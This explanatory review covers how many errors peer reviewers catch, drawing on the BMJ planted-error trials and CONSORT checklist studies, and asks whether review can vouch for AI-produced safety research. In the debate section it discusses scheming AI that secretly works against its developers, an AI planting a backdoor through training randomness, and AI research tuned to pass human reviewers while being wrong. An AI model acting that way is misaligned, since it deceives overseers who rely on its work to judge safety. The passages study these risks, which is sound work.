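# How well peer review catches errors, and what that implies for checking AI-produced safety research

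## What peer review does and how its reliability is measured

In peer review, independent experts examine research in their field, usually before a journal or conference publishes it. Some form of the practice goes back more than 300 years. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (Stephen, 2022) dates today's version, in which outside experts judge a paper's rigour, to after the Second World War. Researchers and many people outside science treat acceptance as a sign that they can build on a result. AI systems now produce a growing share of research, including research on whether AI systems are safe, which makes it more important to know how many of a paper's errors its reviewers catch.

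### From submission to decision

At a journal, an editor first checks whether a manuscript fits the journal and meets its formal standards. Editors reject many papers at this stage, which is called desk rejection. For the rest, the editor invites experts, typically two or three, who read the paper independently and send back comments with a recommendation. The editor then decides, often after one or more rounds of revision. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that of every 100 submissions, editors reject 45 at the desk and 25 after review, and accept 30. They call these figures speculative. They also assume that the average published paper was rejected once before, so a paper that one set of reviewers faulted can still be published after another set reviews it.

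In computer science, conferences do much of the work that journals do in other fields. Authors submit by a common deadline, and the organisers divide the papers among a large committee that often includes submitting authors. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice the previous year's number, and had a committee of 28,000. The 22,977 papers that passed the first formal checks each received at least two human reviews and one from an AI system. Verma adds that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing in academia, nearly always unpaid.

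Reviewers work mainly from the text. Journals rarely require authors to submit data and code, as *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts* points out, so a statistical reviewer can judge whether a method suits the question but cannot vouch for the software that carried it out. In interviews for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US*, most of those who had reviewed for conferences said they do not request data or code unless the conference requires it. *Journal policies and editors’ opinions on peer review* found that 200 of 210 editors would support a reviewer's request for raw data, although about one in six of those 200 wanted a compelling reason first.

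A review takes a few hours. In the surveys that Aczel and colleagues gathered, it typically took between 5 and 8.5 hours. *Scientific sinkhole* found about 4 hours for a first review and 2 for a second look, and *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers’ recommendations* recorded a median of 3 hours at three journals. Reviewers reported all of these times themselves, and people tend to overestimate how long they work. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for AI safety research, estimate that producing a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000. Three six-hour reviews cost about $1,250 at the US academic wage that Aczel and colleagues use. Reviewers with that budget cannot redo the work, but they can check whether the authors' account of it is coherent.

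### The jobs that review is given

Journals want reviewers to do more than catch errors. *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues, 2026) lists several goals of peer review: to check that the research meets the field's standards and its conclusions are valid, to help the authors improve it, to judge its originality and importance, and to decide whether it suits the journal. Acceptance also certifies the paper, since readers who never see the reviews take the journal's name as evidence that someone competent has examined it. The Alignment Journal's founders object that an accept-or-reject decision reduces a large amount of expert work to a single bit.

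Nobody has settled how reviewers should divide their effort among these jobs. *A scoping review on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers* extracted 1,426 statements about the role from the biomedical literature and reduced them to 76 distinct ones. *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial* found that the tasks reviewers consider most important are not the ones editors most often request.

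A journal's decision doesn't show whether reviewers found errors or even looked for them, since it may reject a sound paper for being dull or accept one that nobody checked. Even experiments designed to improve peer review have often measured something other than error detection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) collected 22 randomised trials and compared the interventions' effects on the quality of the final manuscript, the quality of the reviewers' reports, rejection rates and time. One common scale for rating reports, the Review Quality Instrument, has raters give marks from 1 to 5 on eight items, including originality, presentation and the constructiveness of the comments. A courteous, well-organised report can do well on most of these items and still miss a flaw that invalidates the paper.

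### Detection rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Three quantities describe how well review catches errors. The detection rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of real errors that reviewers report. A false alarm is a report of an error that doesn't exist, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound papers that reviewers wrongly fault. The base rate is the share of submitted papers that contain a serious flaw before review.

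The invented counts below show how they fit together. Each flawed paper contains one major error, meaning an error that undermines the paper's conclusion.

| | Reviewers report a major error | Reviewers report none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Sound papers | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The base rate here is 20 in 100, or 20%. The detection rate is 8 in 20, or 40%, and the false alarm rate is 4 in 80, or 5%. If the editor accepts every paper in which reviewers report no major error, 12 of the 88 accepted papers, or about 14%, are flawed.

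A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate and the share of submissions that are flawed. A reviewer who faulted every paper would catch every error but would not help separate flawed papers from sound ones. And if more of the submissions were flawed, the same reviewers would accept a larger proportion of flawed papers. Suppose that 40 of the 100 papers were flawed and the reviewers performed as before. They would miss 24 of the 40 flawed papers and pass 57 of the 60 sound ones, so about 30% of the accepted papers would be flawed.

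### Three kinds of measurement

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers detect errors is to plant some. Researchers insert flaws into a real or invented manuscript, send it to reviewers and count how many each one reports. A 1998 trial at the *British Medical Journal*, one of those collected by Bruce and colleagues, analysed 184 reports on a single fabricated manuscript, and a 2004 trial at the same journal analysed 418. Because the researchers know where the errors are, they can calculate a detection rate, and reviewers in such studies generally miss many of them. The rate is higher when the planted errors are blatant and lower when they are subtle, and planted errors may not resemble accidental ones. The method also doesn't show how common errors are in real manuscripts, and it measures false alarms poorly because a reviewer who reports a flaw that nobody planted may be right.

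Comparing reviewers with one another avoids the need to know the truth. Ordinary submission records will do, provided that at least two people judged each paper. The difficulty is that reviewers who reject most papers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 papers, and each accepts 30 and rejects 70. They both accept 14 of the papers and both reject 54, so they agree on 68%. If each had handed out verdicts at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

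κ = (0.68 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.24

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The labels for values in between are subjective. Bruce and colleagues describe 0.31 as good for raters using the Review Quality Instrument, while *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports 0.79 for a scoring rubric tested on eight alignment papers.

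When reviewers give scores instead of verdicts, researchers usually measure agreement with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between reviewers of the same paper. A value of 1 means that all reviewers of a paper give it the same score, while 0.3 means that only 30% of the variation comes from differences between papers.

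Augusteijn and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that reviewers agree on whether to publish a paper only slightly more often than they would by chance. If so, whether a paper is accepted depends heavily on who reviews it. But low agreement does not always mean that reviewers are failing to catch errors. An editor may pick one reviewer for statistics and another for knowledge of the subject, and each may catch errors the other could not. Reviewers can also agree because they all missed the same error, so agreement measures how consistent they are rather than whether they are right.

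The third approach is to repeat published studies. In a reproduction, researchers re-run the original analysis on the original data or code to check whether they get the reported numbers. In a replication, they repeat the study with new data to see whether the result appears again. Both methods can reveal real errors that reviewers missed, and in several fields a sizeable share of published results has failed one or the other. Repeating studies doesn't measure how many errors reviewers stopped, because hardly anyone repeats the studies in rejected papers. The outcomes can also be hard to interpret, since a replication can fail through bad luck or changed conditions, or succeed because the second team used the same faulty measure as the first.

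### Alignment research and where it appears

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and on testing whether they do. Navaie treats it as a core part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI systems. According to Navaie, it differs from most AI research because it has to establish that a system will not do certain things, even under conditions that nobody tested.

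AI safety research includes several kinds of work. Evaluations test what a model can or will do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network. Researchers also run controlled experiments in which they train or prompt a model, for example to see whether a training method removes deceptive behaviour or only hides it. Interpretability studies try to identify the internal processes behind a model's outputs. Theoretical work offers proofs and conceptual arguments; one paper under review at the Alignment Journal sets out when a panel of AI reviewers, each possibly misaligned, can still safely approve another agent's actions. An overall safety assessment uses many such results to judge how likely it is that a system is safe to deploy.

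A growing part of AI safety research goes through conference review. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract, and found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers (roughly 35) in 2020 to 6.4% (roughly 1,300) in 2025. Silva also found that 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics. Mistakes in the code behind these metrics are the kind that a reviewer who reads only the text is least likely to notice.

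Much other safety research appears without formal review. Authors often release safety research first as preprints, papers they post online themselves. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) describes two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as central places of discussion for parts of the field. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, and 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites. Companies also produce many papers on safety and reliability, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 255 from companies and 438 from academia between January 2020 and March 2025. Some companies post safety work on their own sites too, as OpenAI does on its *Safety* page. Speed is one reason to skip journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the time it takes to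 write papers puts off researchers who expect human-level AI soon.

It is hard to say how much of the unreviewed work later gets formal review. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) provides the nearest figure. It traced the research cited in public comments on AI regulation and found that preprints made up 41.9% of the citations. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Some of the others were too recent to have done so, and the sample covers AI research in general. Forum comments can be probing, but the Alignment Journal's founders consider them very uneven and think that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert scrutiny. Checks by outsiders seem rare even among full papers. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central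 claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, but they make it unlikely that such checks are common.

The Alignment Journal is an attempt to fill the gap. It opened for submissions in October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*), and it pays its reviewers. However, its scope is narrow. The editors decline without review benchmark papers, many interpretability results, and any evaluation that lacks a theoretical or conceptual advance. Soon after the journal opened, all four papers on its public list still needed reviewers.

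AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them carry out long tasks on their own, are now adding to the supply of research. They write code, run experiments, analyse results, prove theorems and draft papers. The nonprofit Resolution heavily automates both theoretical and empirical alignment research. *Fighting Fire with Fire* attributes rising journal submissions to authors' use of AI and warns of strained review capacity. Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, cites reports that the Association for Computational Linguistics received more than 17,000 papers in its latest submission cycle, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days, but was receiving as many in 19.

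## Four answers to whether reviewed AI safety research can be relied on

AI agents can now produce safety research faster than experts can read it closely. Developers want to use that research to decide whether their next system is safe to deploy, so they need a way to tell which results to trust. Researchers disagree about whether peer review, or anything like it, can provide this. Some expect expert reviewers to succeed if they have help. Some would leave most of the reading to AI. Others think human and AI reviewers alike will miss the errors that matter most, and still others think reading a paper is the wrong way to test it.

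### Judging research is easier than producing it

In 2022 Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, set out a plan for automating alignment research in a short post, *alignment mvp*. Leike argued that people may never solve the whole problem of aligning very capable AI by themselves, but may not have to. They need only build a "minimal viable product", an AI system capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. The system would generate many ideas and people would pick out the good ones. Leike found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to think of one, and wondered what the best of a million ideas from a future language model would look like.

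Leike's longer post that December, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, defended the premise that evaluation is easier than generation. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Football fans can see which team is winning without being able to play at that level, and employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. Leike estimates that writing a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes at least 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12, with four reviewers spending three hours each. NeurIPS once had separate committees judge the same papers. The experiment became famous for the noise it found in their decisions, but Leike thinks it also showed a meaningful signal.

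The NeurIPS example is weaker than the others. Agreement between committees doesn't show that either was right, and Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that NeurIPS will accept. Leike also argues, without relying on examples, that if people can't recognise good alignment research, then human researchers are in trouble too. Someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find a solution alone.

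Leike admits that evaluating work is sometimes harder than producing it. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Work designed to deceive may also be much harder to judge than honest work. An AI system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Reviewers who suspect a piece of code is dangerous can't run it to see what happens, and may find it easier to rewrite the code than to find the flaw. Leike proposes throwing out whatever people can't rigorously evaluate, including correct work that the system can't justify. In effect, this accepts more false alarms in return for fewer missed errors.

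Critics object to having people pick the best ideas. A LessWrong reader, commenting on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, argues that selecting strategies that look promising to a reviewer also selects strategies that fool the reviewer. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of Leike's million ideas are good, and that reviewers recognise all 100 but wrongly approve one in 1,000 of the rest. About 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 ideas they approve would be bad. The same reviewers would do well with a short list from careful colleagues, because a larger share of those ideas would be good.

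Judging research may also be easier than producing it and still be too hard. *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025) summarises this worry and attributes it to two alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth. In 2021 people were unsure whether Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, was right about how suddenly AI would advance. The worry is that readers of AI-written research will likewise find its points reasonable but not know whether they are correct.

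### Judging the paper and judging its source

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), shares Leike's hope and examines evaluation more closely. An evaluator can focus on an output, such as a paper, or on the process that produced it. For example, a reader can check a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or can rely on the authors' reputation and on other physicists' review of it.

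Most real judgements mix the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a manager's checks catch an employee's accidental bugs but not bugs the employee is trying to hide. The checks may still be enough if the manager has good reason to trust the employee.

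This distinction weakens Leike's argument that anyone who doubts people's ability to judge AI research must also doubt their ability to judge human research. Reviewers often have good evidence that a human author was trying to get things right. They have less such evidence about an AI author, so they have to catch more flaws by reading. Carlsmith suggests gathering the missing evidence by experiment. If an AI trained on easy physics problems also does well on harder ones that people can still check, that is some reason to trust it on problems they can't. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings might also show whether it is trying to do good work. A scheming AI, one that secretly works against its developers, could corrupt both kinds of evidence, so Carlsmith treats scheming as a separate problem that calls for stricter standards.

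How well people can judge research also depends on what they can check it against. Sometimes the aim is to improve a number. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to improve models' results on safety benchmarks. Much other alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which experiments and mathematics expose mistakes, and Carlsmith expects people to judge it about as well as they judge biology or physics. But theories of agency, accounts of how AI might become dangerous, and large parts of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) are conceptual. People can judge these only by thinking and arguing, and Carlsmith considers their record at this weak. The proposal is to automate the experimental work first, then use it to test and improve ways of judging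 the conceptual work. Carlsmith thinks this has a real chance of success but finds failure "unfortunately plausible".

### AI reviewers can do the reading

King and Worthington (2026), both at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, make the boldest case for AI reviewers in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They write about scholarly journals in general rather than safety research, and claim that AI-written reviews are now better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Earlier researchers had said only that AI should supplement human reviewers. King and Worthington think their result bears on what journals should do now. They see possible gains in the speed and quality of publication and less hostility between authors and reviewers, but also warn of "concerning downsides".

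The case is strongest when AI review is compared with current human review. King and Worthington list familiar complaints that human reviewers often disagree, miss major errors, and resist unorthodox findings, and that some lack expertise or serve their own interests. Someone who relies on a paper because such reviewers approved it has little reason to reject one that passed a better review by an AI. In safety research, AI reviewers could also keep up with AI authors and read the many preprints and forum posts that now get no formal review, though King and Worthington don't make this argument.

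However, the review that finds the fatal error is not always the best one. The human reviewers in King and Worthington's comparison had instructions to help authors improve their drafts, not to decide whether a paper met a given standard. The comparison also didn't test whether the reviews led to better papers, or what would happen if a whole field switched to AI reviewers. Jessica worries about the effect on a whole field, because even a tool that only tells human reviewers which checks a paper passed will encourage authors to write papers that pass those checks. They may then spend less effort on theory or exploratory work and more on looking rigorous.

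Leike and Carlsmith would use AI reviewers too, but they would keep a person as the judge. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. An AI might split a difficult evaluation into smaller ones, or two AIs might debate a paper's merits in front of a human. Leike, in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents this as another use of the principle that evaluation should be easier than generation. Carlsmith is less sure how far it can go. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, however well an AI divided up the task, and experts might be just as unable to evaluate research far beyond their own level. Carlsmith thinks the prospects are better for AI research that is only as good as the best human work.

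### Reviewers share the errors that matter most

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, starts from plans like Leike's and Carlsmith's. It argues that even if the AI agents doing the research are not scheming, the research could pass extensive human checks and still be catastrophically wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. Deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a much more capable one is such a task, though writing code for an experiment usually is not. Alignment research involves many decisions like this because nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers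 have to measure something else and judge how much they can infer from it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if people train AI agents on their own flawed judgements, the errors the agents make will tend to be ones that people approve, and reviewers with the same biases will then fail to catch them.

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new system isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same false theory of how AI systems behave, they fail together. Anyone who counted them as ten independent findings would be far too confident, and a reviewer who saw only one paper might have no reason to object.

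Bowkis and colleagues concede that human research contains such errors too, and that many of current AI systems' mistakes are fairly easy to catch. They want better ways of training and supervising agents on fuzzy tasks, including trials on questions whose answers someone already knows, and don't ask developers to give up on automation. They object to treating reviewers' approval as evidence of correctness on tasks where reviewers' judgement is unreliable.

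Wentworth had made a related argument in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), which compares people who hand alignment research to an AI to the client in a comedy sketch. The client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink, and doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. For the same reason, Wentworth argues, the client can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud. Trial and error won't help, because the client can't correct a failure without noticing it.

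*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) argues that the main danger from the first very powerful AI systems is "slop", research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Their developers would believe they had learned how to align a superintelligence, and would then build one. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal might not prevent this. Wentworth points out that it is much easier to find an argument that sounds good to a particular team than to find a real solution.

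People successfully rely on work they couldn't have done themselves, such as an accountant's. A reader replying to *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* argues that open debate would hardly work if ideas were not easier to check than to invent. Carlsmith adds that companies have strong commercial reasons to fix sloppy or flattering AI output, because it also hampers research on making AI more capable. But Carlsmith also notes that a company can try again after a failed training run, while one that deploys a dangerous system because it trusted a bad safety case may not be able to.

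Wentworth advises people who hope to use AI for alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves, because even partial understanding makes them better at spotting failures. Wentworth and Leike therefore disagree mostly about how much expertise is enough to judge the research, and whether anyone has it yet.

### Repeating and proving the work

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that many developers of AI reviewers have chosen the wrong target. They train or prompt a model to write reviews like a person's, or to predict the score a person would give. But human reviewers are short of time and often rely on signs of quality, such as benchmark gains or technical-looking prose, so a model that imitates them produces more scores without more checking. The paper proposes using AI as a hostile auditor instead, for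 instance to test whether a submission's code matches its text, and having it leave evidence that others can inspect.

They back this up with a simple mathematical model of a journal or conference. Reviewers verify a share *q* of the papers and score the rest on appearances. How large *q* can be depends on what You and colleagues call verification pressure:

Λ = R × C / B

Here R is the number of claims that arrive in a given period, C is the cost of decisive evidence about one claim, and B is the amount of checking that the community can do in that period. If Λ is 1 or less, reviewers can verify everything. Above that, *q* = 1/Λ. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

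ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

where *r* compares how much the errors in appearance-based scores vary with how much the papers' true value varies. Suppose that claims arrive four times as fast as the community can check them, so that *q* is 0.25, and that *r* is 1. The correlation is 0.80. If the number of claims doubles and checking capacity stays the same, it falls to about 0.75.

The formula's result is slightly too high because it treats each score as a blend of verified truth and appearance, while You and colleagues say that reviewers either verify a paper or don't. On that assumption, the term (1 − q) should not be squared, and the 0.80 becomes about 0.76, though the direction of the result is the same. The model also covers authors' incentives. As checks become rarer, authors gain more from polishing appearances, and past a certain point they do best by putting no effort into being correct.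 A field can reach that point while its reputation is still high.

The cost C depends on both how much work it takes to check the evidence and how decisive that evidence is. Checking a long proof may take months but settles the matter, whereas a simulation that leaves out the mechanism of interest is easy to run but settles little. Many safety tests may be closer to the simulation. Another team can easily re-run an honesty test on today's model, but they won't learn from it how a more capable successor will behave. Verification then confirms the reported result, but interpreting it still takes the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

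Navaie also wants independent verification, but because of the harm a failure could cause. In most AI research a success rate of 99.9% would be excellent. In safety research the remaining 0.1% may be what matters, so a claim should need stronger evidence when its failure would be more severe and harder to reverse. Navaie would treat every safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive serious attempts to refute it. The model is aviation, where the design target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't suggest that figure for AI, which lacks the failure records to support one.

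Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, one of which is independent verification. The code includes a scoring rubric and four levels of disclosure, intended to let outsiders check work without making dangerous or commercially confidential details public. It is meant to make safety claims easier to inspect and challenge, as standards for clinical trials have done in medicine. Navaie doesn't claim that following the code would certify a system as safe, since no finite set of tests can cover every situation a general-purpose AI might meet.

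### Where the answers agree and part

Everyone in this debate accepts that a paper can look good to its reviewers and be wrong. There is also little dispute that mathematical proofs can be checked reliably. Leike's example of a safe and useful AI researcher is a theorem prover whose proofs a separate program checks, and Bowkis and colleagues count proving a theorem among the tasks with clear criteria for success. The disagreement is over how much of the case for a system's safety can be made through mathematical proof.

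Several of them propose similar experiments to settle the question. Leike would make AI answers deliberately worse and measure how well people notice, with and without AI help. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments. Bowkis and colleagues would have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, helped by AI, try to find them.

The arguments of Leike and Carlsmith depend most on how many errors human reviewers catch. If experts miss most of the serious flaws in papers by honest colleagues, they may not judge research well enough, even if judging it is easier than producing it. A low detection rate would make it easier for AI reviewers to outperform human ones, as King and Worthington say they already do, but outperforming poor reviewers is a modest achievement. Adding reviewers works if they miss different errors, but Bowkis and colleagues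 expect them all to miss some of the most important ones.

Users of research need to know how many errors survive review, which depends on how many were there to begin with as well as on how well reviewers catch them. You et al. expect authors to put less effort into being right as checks become rarer, which would leave reviewers with more errors to catch. They also differ from King and Worthington on what makes an AI reviewer good. They want it to give evidence that others can inspect, whereas King and Worthington asked judges which review was better.

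Nearly all the evidence about reviewers comes from papers that people wrote. It applies to AI-written research if AI systems make roughly the same mistakes as people. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot, partly because training for human approval removes the ones that people notice. If they are right, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the mistakes in AI-written research than studies of human-written papers suggest.

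The remaining disagreement is about what happens after review misses an error. Leike, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. If so, fairly reliable review may be enough, because later work will expose much of what it misses. But a reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that companies can measure progress in capabilities by revenue and recover from their failures, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement and may not allow a second attempt. If the first clear sign of an error is a disaster, even a few missed errors could be too many.

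## How many planted errors human reviewers catch

Medical journals began planting errors in manuscripts in the 1990s to test their reviewers. In the largest of these experiments, the average reviewer reported about three in ten of the major errors. Reviewers varied widely in how many errors they found, and some kinds of error were much easier to find than others.

### Experiments at two medical journals

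In *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a report of a fictitious trial of propranolol for migraine, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to all the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who returned reviews missed about two thirds of the major errors. 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, though this is probably what readers most want reviewers to check.

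Reviewers who found more errors gave harsher verdicts. The 117 who recommended rejection reported 39% of the major errors on average. The 67 who asked for revisions reported 30%, and the 15 who would have accepted the paper reported 17%.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn ran a similar experiment at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) in the same year. They added eight weaknesses in methods, analysis and interpretation to a paper that the journal had accepted but not yet printed, and sent it to 420 reviewers. About half replied, and they commented on an average of two weaknesses. None spotted more than five, as *The Peer Review Process* notes. The experiment was mainly meant to test whether reviewers do better if they don't know who wrote the paper, or if they have to sign their reports. Neither made any difference to the number of weaknesses reviewers reported.

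The largest experiment also took place at the BMJ. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested whether short courses make reviewers better. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) used the same reviews to identify which errors reviewers find and which they miss.

Schroter and colleagues began with three published papers, each reporting a randomised controlled trial, a study in which chance decides who gets which treatment. They chose trials that compared ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records, so that any medical reviewer could follow them. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and any mention of the location, and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. About half of the 1,256 reviewers they considered agreed to take part, and the 2008 analysis covers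 607 of them. The researchers randomly assigned each reviewer to a one-day workshop, a self-teaching package, or no training.

Everyone reviewed the first paper before any training. The second paper went out two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that. Reviewers had three weeks for each paper and received the BMJ's usual guidance. They knew the papers were part of a study, and the journal did not pay them. Two researchers who did not know each reviewer's group separately counted the major errors each report identified. Their counts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, so careless marking can't explain the results.

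On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, so the averages are fairly precise. They may be a little too high for reviewers in general, because weaker reviewers tended to drop out. Those who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

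Reviewers also varied widely around these averages. The number of major errors each reviewer found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally good, luck would have produced a standard deviation of no more than about 1.4. Some must therefore have had considerably more skill, or put in considerably more effort, than others.

### Which errors they notice

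Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other major error in all three BMJ papers. This error means that something other than chance influenced who received which treatment, which undermines the main reason for running a randomised trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors concerning a study's context. These errors may be harder to catch than errors in randomisation because a reviewer has to compare the paper with things that aren't in it. The methods section should describe the randomisation, and anyone who has learned how trials work knows to check it.

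Reviewers may also catch fewer errors when they like the result. Emerson and colleagues (2010) gave 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report. The methods sections were identical, but the treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other. Reviewers reported more errors in the version with no effect, according to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE). They were also less likely to recommend publishing it and gave its methods lower marks.

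Reviewers may have read the disappointing version more suspiciously and found more errors, or they may have noticed as many in both versions but written down more when they needed reasons to reject the paper. Either way, the version with the favourable result got an easier review. If the same happens in safety research, reviewers will report the fewest errors in papers claiming that a safeguard works, which are the papers developers are most likely to rely on.

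### Training helps a little

Short training helped the BMJ's reviewers find more errors, but they still missed about two thirds of the major ones. On the second paper, reviewers who had used the self-teaching package reported an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors, and those who had attended the full-day workshop reported 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Training raised the detection rate from about 24% to about 34%.

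By the third paper, the trained groups' advantage had shrunk. They found 3.37 and 3.18 errors, compared with 2.71 for the untrained group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' first scores and the number of comparisons. The gap narrowed because the untrained group improved more. The trained reviewers' scores did not fall, although people often describe the result as training wearing off. The untrained group may have learned from practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to find, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

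About four in five reviewers who went to a workshop thought their reviews would improve, as did a similar share of those who used the package. But editors who rated the reports without knowing who had written them saw only a slight change. The self-taught group scored 0.29 higher than the untrained group on the five-point Review Quality Instrument, and Schroter and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference below 0.4 would be too small to matter to an editor.

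Bruce and colleagues combined four trials of ways to improve reviewers' reports, with 616 reviewers in total, and found no effect on the quality of the reports. Some of the trials tested feedback from editors or mentoring by a senior reviewer. Results varied widely between the trials, and many participants dropped out, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Longer experience may help more than a short course. Schroter and colleagues point to earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in statistics or epidemiology wrote better reviews. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, describes a study of prepublication reviews of retracted papers. The reviewers who spotted the problems had been reviewing for an average of 6.2 years, compared with 4.4 for the others, and tended to know the topic better. These are only correlations. People who are good at finding errors may be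 more likely to study statistics or to keep getting invited to review.

### Checklists catch more and raise more false alarms

An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because there is no wrong sentence on the page. For example, a trial report may omit how the researchers kept doctors from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. Medical journals try to prevent such gaps with a reporting guideline called CONSORT, which lists what the report of a randomised trial should contain.

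Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested whether a checklist based on CONSORT would help people find omissions. They collected the original submissions of 119 trial reports that 24 medical journals later published, along with the first-round reviews of each, and planted no errors in them. They then recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial. Each completed an online training module and checked one manuscript with the checklist, in a suggested maximum of 30 minutes.

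The tool had specific questions about what the report should say under each of eight parts of the CONSORT guideline. It also included a question on whether the authors had switched their primary outcome from the one they registered in advance. Pairs of specialists in appraising trials assessed every manuscript to establish the right answers. They counted an item as incomplete only if the gap would seriously hinder someone trying to combine the trial with others.

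The junior researchers found 86% of the incompletely reported CONSORT items. The journals' own reviewers had found 20%, even though each manuscript had about 2.5 of them on average and Chauvin and colleagues counted an item as found if any one of them had raised it. Results varied a great deal from item to item:

| What was missing or changed | Journal reviewers: found | Journal reviewers: false alarms | Checklist users: found | Checklist users: false alarms |
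|---|---|---|---|---|
| How chance assigned the treatments | 34% | 23% | 76% | 15% |
| Full results for each outcome | 33% | 35% | 94% | 44% |
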